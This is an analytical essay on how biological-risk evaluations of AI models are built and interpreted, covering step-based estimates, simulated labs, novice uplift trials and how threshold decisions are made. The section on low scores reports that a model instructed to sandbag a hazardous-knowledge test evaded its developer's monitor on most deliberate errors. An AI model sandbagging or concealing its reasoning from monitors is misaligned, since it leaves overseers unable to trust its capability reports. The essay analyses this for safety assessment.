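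Finally, the estimate depends on the tester having listed every necessary step. If the tester forgot three, each with a 70% chance of success, the 20% for the bookcase falls to about 7%. Such omissions are unlikely to be random, because the method favours steps that produce a file, and those are mostly computer work, which language models are good at. Liu and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their tasks, which an agent can largely complete by writing code. Handling samples, buying materials and dealing with suppliers are harder to record in a file. If the system does worse at these than at writing code, the steps a tester can check will make the whole task look easier than it is.

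A map can also miss an easier route, and then the estimate is too low. Specialists draw these maps from the methods they know, so a capable system might find a route that the map leaves out. Nobody can calculate the size of this error from the step scores.

### Running the whole task as well

Testers can check the transitions between steps by giving the system its own output from one step as the starting point for the next. This takes little extra work if the steps already run on a computer. Testers should also keep the version in which each step has a clean start, because the difference between the two scores shows how much worse the system does when it has to build on its own output.

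Testing the joins between steps doesn't show whether the system could have made the plan. To find out, the tester needs to run the same harmless task undivided, stating only the goal, and compare the result with the estimate from the steps. Suppose the steps predict a 20% success rate. If the agent completes 12 of 30 whole runs, it is probably repairing its mistakes or has found another route. If it completes only one, something is missing from the map of steps or going wrong at the joins, because a true rate of 20% would produce one or fewer successes only about 1% of the time.

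Whole runs are a poor substitute for step tests when the system rarely succeeds. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and testers can't tell which step caused the failures without reading the records. Testers can learn more from each run by correcting the work after a failure and letting the agent continue. The run no longer counts as an end-to-end success, but it shows how the agent handles the later steps in context. When every run succeeds, dividing the task saves little. If the steps are independent, ten flawless runs of each of the five steps give the same assurance as ten flawless runs of the whole task. In both cases, the true end-to-end success rate could still be as low as 74%.

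Expert reading can cover some of what the checks miss. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it used automated tasks that included robot code, screening evasion, protein design and training biological AI models. Its scientists also questioned a version of the model without safeguards and assessed the answers by hand. Hand grading brings back the grading ceiling, but only for the parts of the work that no program can check. *ABC-Bench* similarly sketches a longer chain in which question-and-rubric tests cover the first decision and agents' artefacts cover the later steps.

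Running a whole biology task would normally take weeks in a laboratory, so testers have begun to use simulations. Because the tester writes the rules of the simulated system, a program can check the final conclusion against them, as well as checking the steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions one such test, the Vals Science Index, in which a model runs experiments to infer how a simulated system works.

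Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory project for GPT-6.2 is another such test. According to the system card, which Turner quotes, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage assessment to confirm its first findings. It received no further guidance once a run had started, so nobody told it the next step or corrected its mistakes before they affected later steps. The simulation tested whether the model could plan the work and connect the steps, which ABC-Bench does not test.

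The results are hard to apply to a real laboratory. A simulation contains only the mishaps its programmers thought to include, so it may leave out contamination or a mislabelled tube. This one also assumed an advanced facility with several resources to support the model, which few novices would have. These assumptions make the test easier than reality, but a simulation can also be too pessimistic, as the robot experiments showed.

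OpenAI doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for the test. Models can be compared without one, so the large improvements that thezvi mentions can still be real and important. But it's unclear how much of the workflow a model would have to complete before the result should cause concern. The share completed may also be the wrong basis for a threshold. A model that completes 80% of the work might have left out only a final report, or it might have mixed up the samples on the first day and carried on correctly from there.

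## What the scores predict and how they decide a threshold

Developers choose safeguards based on what people could do with a model, but most of their scores measure what the model does alone. Two studies from February 2026, both using models from 2025, instead compared people who had language models with similar people who had only the internet. One study used written and coding tasks, and the other took place in a laboratory.

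### Novices on the same questions as the models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, gave biology novices questions from eight benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each. On tasks with models, participants could use several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the answers.

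On the virology test, novices averaged 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists averaged 22.2%. The pattern was the same on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where novices scored 10.4% with only the internet and 41.3% with models, and experts scored 31.0%. On a third test, which covers general molecular biology, experts outscored the novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

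Models clearly raised the novices' scores, but it is less clear that novices with models do better than virologists. Two novices answered each of 60 of the virology questions. If half of the answers came from novices with models, the standard error of that group's score is nearly 6 percentage points, about the same as its lead over the virologists. The novices also had up to 90 minutes for each question, whereas the virologists had 15 to 30.

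The researchers summarise the overall effect by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This appears to be a ratio of odds, where

Odds = p/(1 − p)

An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the 17% the researchers report after adjustment. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large effect.

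The models alone usually scored higher than the novices who used them. On the virology test, o3 alone had scored 43.8%, about 16 points more than the novices who could consult it. (The Hindustan Times reported 55% to 61% for models alone, but those were newer systems, which these novices didn't have.) The comparison is rough, because the novices answered only some of the questions and used a mixture of models. But the models were also clearly ahead on the molecular biology test, with 49.2% against the novices' 25.3%.

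Part of the loss probably comes from the all-or-nothing scoring rule, since a novice who rejects the model's correct answer on one statement loses the whole mark. Most participants tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring makes sense on questions where the models beat most people, but a novice can't easily tell which questions those are. Even when participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

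On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence that novices improve on what a model can do alone, because the study used only 18 of the questions and a few participants found some of them online.

How much a model helps also depends on what other resources the user has. For a long virology task, the researchers gave both groups the published paper the task was based on. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without them 58.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suspect that much of the models' usual help comes from finding the right literature, which was unnecessary here because both groups already had the paper.

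### The laboratory trial

Written answers can't show whether a novice could do the lab work. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, a co-author of the Active Site trial says the trial was meant to fill this gap. By early 2025, o3 could outscore most virologists on questions about their own specialities, but nobody knew how much this ability would help a beginner in the lab.

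*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to have language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

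The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. In the group with models, 5.2% completed that sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models was 6.6%, the rate with them could have been anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

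The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results for individual tasks were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. But the researchers compared the groups on four such tasks, and if the four were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

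After seeing that so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 86%. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four.

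Hong and colleagues conclude that the uplift was probably modest and that the data likely rule out effects above 2.6 times. That limit applies to one task. If help made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be 1.42³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely. The statistical model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32 times, so the trial provides no evidence that the gains compounded. But its participants worked on separate tasks and did not have to carry their own products from one to the next.

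Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap between this result and the models' test scores may arise because specialists write the benchmark questions, in technical language and with the relevant details included. A novice may not know which details matter or what to ask next, and may not notice a wrong answer. They also suggest that participants used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those who had models never uploaded a picture, although pictures could have helped with problems such as judging the health of cells. Participants who used the models more didn't clearly do better, but the interval around the estimated effect is wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

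During the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that watching someone perform a technique can teach things that a written answer can't.

### Better advice and the same hands

Neither study settles what novices could do with the models of late 2026, because models have since improved and people have had more practice with them. Such results can go out of date quickly. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, neither group scored above zero on the Screening Evasion task from ABC-Bench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later averaged 0.78 on that task by itself.

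How much the laboratory result would change depends on why people failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had seen signs of this in the DNA assembly task, where people with models asked for materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often. Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models give more accurate advice on these points.

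This makes the null result less reassuring. If wrong advice stopped people in 2025, better advice could help more of them past those obstacles, and closed-form tests are fairly good at detecting better advice. However, a person who gets past one obstacle may fail at the next. Because the participants never reached the later problems, nobody can tell from the old conversations how many would have finished if every answer had been right.

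*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, goes further and argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, even with a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time, so basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine.

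SecureBio considers the Active Site trial the only uplift study so far that is large enough to count as strong evidence, and reports that Active Site plans more. But researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, while developers release new models every few months. SecureBio therefore proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with vaccine research, where scientists use measurements such as antibody levels to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. If participants in a trial fail because a model gives bad advice about a particular method, testers can write benchmark questions about that method and see whether the next model answers them correctly.

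The idea is promising, but one trial isn't enough to test it. A trial with one generation of models gives roughly one benchmark score and one measurement of uplift, so it can't show how uplift changes as scores rise. Researchers would need trials at several levels of performance to see that. The change may also be sudden. SecureBio gives the example of coding agents, which became widely useful almost as soon as they passed a certain level of reliability.

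Even a clear laboratory result wouldn't translate directly into a probability of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably expected other obstacles, such as motive, money and equipment, to remain.

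### From mixed scores to a capability level

Developers have to decide before these questions are answered. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests for High and four prediction tests for Critical. On the tests for High, the model scored above the indicative threshold on three if refusals count as correct, and on two if they don't. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The model scored below every threshold on the tests for Critical, and OpenAI did not treat it as Critical.

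The number of tests on which a system scores above the threshold means little unless we know how often each test is wrong. The table assumes that the four tests are independent and that 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones score above each test's threshold.

| Rule for treating the level as reached | Dangerous systems caught | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test above threshold | 99.8% | 59% |
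| At least three tests above threshold | 82% | 3% |
| All four tests above threshold | 41% | 0.2% |

A developer that worries more about missing a dangerous system than about restricting a harmless one will prefer a rule near the top of the table. Adding tests changes the error rates less in practice than in the table, because real tests are less independent than the table's figures assume. A model with a lot of virology knowledge will tend to do well on all of them.

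OpenAI's decision not to rely on Astra's low score on ProtocolQA seems right. One low score could outweigh three high ones if an attacker needs every skill tested, because a model that lacks one of them could not help him with every step. But he might get the missing skill from a search engine or a colleague. ProtocolQA also tests much the same skill as TroubleshootingBench, on which Astra scored above the threshold, so the low score could come from strict marking or vague questions as easily as from a gap in ability.

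Anthropic reasoned similarly when it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The next threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached it.

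Both companies acted at the lower level because they couldn't show that the danger was absent, but they were satisfied that it was absent at the higher level, where the potential harm is greater. These positions are consistent if the evidence for absence is strong. OpenAI's evidence is mainly a set of low scores, so its decision about the higher level depends on how well a low score can show that the danger is absent.

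### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Epoch AI writes that poor performance on the common benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good performance is "highly ambiguous". Like other proxy tasks, the benchmarks mostly test skills that a dangerous system would need but many harmless systems also have.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, quantifies this. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 200 are dangerous, so the probability that a given system is dangerous is 20% before testing. The test puts 95% of the dangerous systems and 60% of the harmless ones above its threshold.

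| | Above threshold | Below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems | 190 | 10 |
| Harmless systems | 480 | 320 |
| Share that is dangerous | 190/670 = 28% | 10/330 = 3% |

In an invented example, a score above the threshold raises the probability that a system is dangerous only from 20% to 28%, while a score below it lowers the probability to 3%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the same asymmetry appears whenever a test is easy enough that nearly all dangerous systems and many harmless ones do well on it.

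A probability of 28% can still justify strong safeguards. Let L be the loss from leaving a dangerous system unprotected and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. Safeguards are worth having when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

p > C/(C + L)

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%, so the high score justifies safeguards and the low one doesn't. If the loss were only twice the cost, the cut-off would be 33%, and even the high score wouldn't justify them. So two people can agree about a test result but disagree about the safeguards, because one gives more weight to lost research or less to the harm. A low cut-off fits SecureBio's view that missing a danger is the much worse error.

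With a low cut-off, a prior probability of 20% already justifies safeguards before the test. Only a low score can then change the decision, by letting the developer remove or relax the safeguards. A precautionary policy therefore depends heavily on whether low scores are trustworthy.

Several low scores are better evidence than one, though probably not much better. If the four tests for Critical had the error rates in the example and were independent, four scores below threshold would reduce the probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to about 0.006%. If they all measured the same thing in the same way, the probability would be the same 3% as after one test. OpenAI's four tests cover different biology, so they are more informative than one test repeated. But the same model took them all, and OpenAI set their thresholds largely by opinion. Setting a threshold too high is a particular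 problem because dangerous systems then also score below it. If only half of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones could reach the threshold, the probability after a low score would be about 12%.

### Low scores from capable models

A low score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can do. SecureBio treats most scores as lower limits, because a determined user may use better tools, instructions or further training to get more out of a model. Poor elicitation, the failure to bring out a model's abilities, affects dangerous and harmless systems alike. Deliberate underperformance could be worse, because the most dangerous systems might do it most. The table applies each problem to the 1,000 systems above.

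| What happens | Probability of danger after a high score | Probability of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| The test works as designed | 28% | 3% |
| Poor elicitation halves the number above threshold in both groups | 28% | 16% |
| Half of the dangerous systems that would score high hide their ability | 17% | 25% |

Poor elicitation doesn't change what a high score means, but it removes most of the reassurance a low score would give. With a cut-off of 5%, the developer would need safeguards whatever the result. In the last row, the test is misleading because danger is more likely after a low score than it was before testing. This happens once dangerous systems hide their ability more than 37% of the time, because they then score above the threshold less often than harmless ones do.

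There is no evidence that any current model hides its ability this often, or that it does so selectively. But when OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP and avoid detection, the company's monitor missed most of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitor reads, and less likely to include incriminating remarks in it. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in its broader tests. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can hide its ability than that it tends to do so. Still, developers can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning to confirm that a low score reflects the model's real ability, and OpenAI says that auditors need other methods.

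One alternative is to train a copy of the model on similar problems with known answers. If its score on new problems then jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already. Testers can also compare the model with its own results elsewhere. A model that designs proteins well for a drug company and fails at a similar task in a safety test deserves a closer look. (The comparison isn't conclusive, since two tasks that look alike to a tester may need different skills.)

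Developers may have reasons to prefer low scores. SecureBio points out that a company could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test while the model's underlying ability keeps growing. Epoch AI notes that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions, and says this is a reason to put more trust in tests by outside organisations. But outside testers need access to the model before its release, and they need enough time to elicit its best work, because a quick independent test can also produce a falsely low score.

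### How much evidence is enough

People who disagree about these decisions mostly accept the same test results but differ over what a result must show before a developer should act on it.

SecureBio argues for acting on benchmark results until better evidence is available. Actual incidents would be stronger evidence than even a laboratory trial, but waiting for them would be reckless, and they might be hard to interpret. SecureBio expects that the first people to cause harm with AI will be those who could almost have done so without it, so investigators may struggle to prove that the model made the difference. A trial with complete novices would also miss the effect on such people. SecureBio has a stake in the tests it is defending, but it is frank about their faults. Its strongest argument is that large trials can't keep up with new models.

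Epoch AI gave the precaution more qualified support in June 2025. It thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because the existing tests left the danger plausible, but it did not think they were strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Sceptics had pointed out that an attacker also needs a laboratory and supplies, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI accepted that the tests hardly covered this, but replied that many people already have access to laboratories.

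The trial with mid-2025 models strengthened the sceptics' case about that generation, but it doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. The trial hadn't begun when Anthropic made its decision, and the result doesn't rule out a meaningful uplift. By the cost formula above, a developer can be right to take a precaution against a danger that later turns out to be small.

In a 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues argued that nobody can say whether a model increases biological risk without a sound threat model and a rigorous way to test it. They found the research of the time immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models then available did not pose an immediate risk. That conclusion is too old to apply to current systems, but developers still need a threat model to know whether 31% on a virology test is a worrying score, or whether the test covers a step that an attacker would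 find difficult. The weakness of the review's position is that building and testing a good threat model takes years. If developers did nothing in the meantime, they would be treating a lack of good evidence as evidence of safety.

Harder tests would make high scores less ambiguous, and Epoch AI thinks they may be needed to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose 80% of dangerous systems but only 10% of harmless ones score above the threshold on a harder test. If the probability of danger is again 20% before testing, a high score would raise it to 67%, which would alarm even someone very reluctant to impose restrictions. A low score would lower it to 5%, which is slightly less reassuring than a low score on the easy test. Developers can use the two tests in sequence. A system that scores above the threshold on the easy test has a 28% probability of being dangerous. If the tests are otherwise independent,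 a high score on the hard test raises this to 76%, and a low score reduces it to 8%.

A test must be hard for harmless systems and still possible for dangerous ones, so testers again need a threat model to tell the two apart. Adding obscure facts that no attacker needs would lower the scores without making them more informative. SecureBio adds that testers must often keep the most relevant tests private because they come closest to real threats, and private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

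Laboratory trials can also overestimate or underestimate uplift. Epoch AI warned before the Active Site results that a trial might exaggerate uplift by using tasks that are too simple, or by supplying a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. A trial might also underestimate uplift, because real attackers could have more time and stronger motivation than paid volunteers. SecureBio worries that people will read a null result as "no risk" when it means that the design couldn't detect the risk. The Active Site trial is close to that case for its main outcome, because it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, but its results for separate tasks are more informative.

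It would help if developers said in advance which results would make them relax a precaution, as well as which would make them adopt one. A reasonable condition for relaxing the lower-level protections might be a trial large enough to rule out a 1.5-fold uplift with current models, both in novices and in people with some laboratory training. Agreement on such conditions may be easier to reach than the public argument suggests. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed its forecasters the trial's results and each other's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably.
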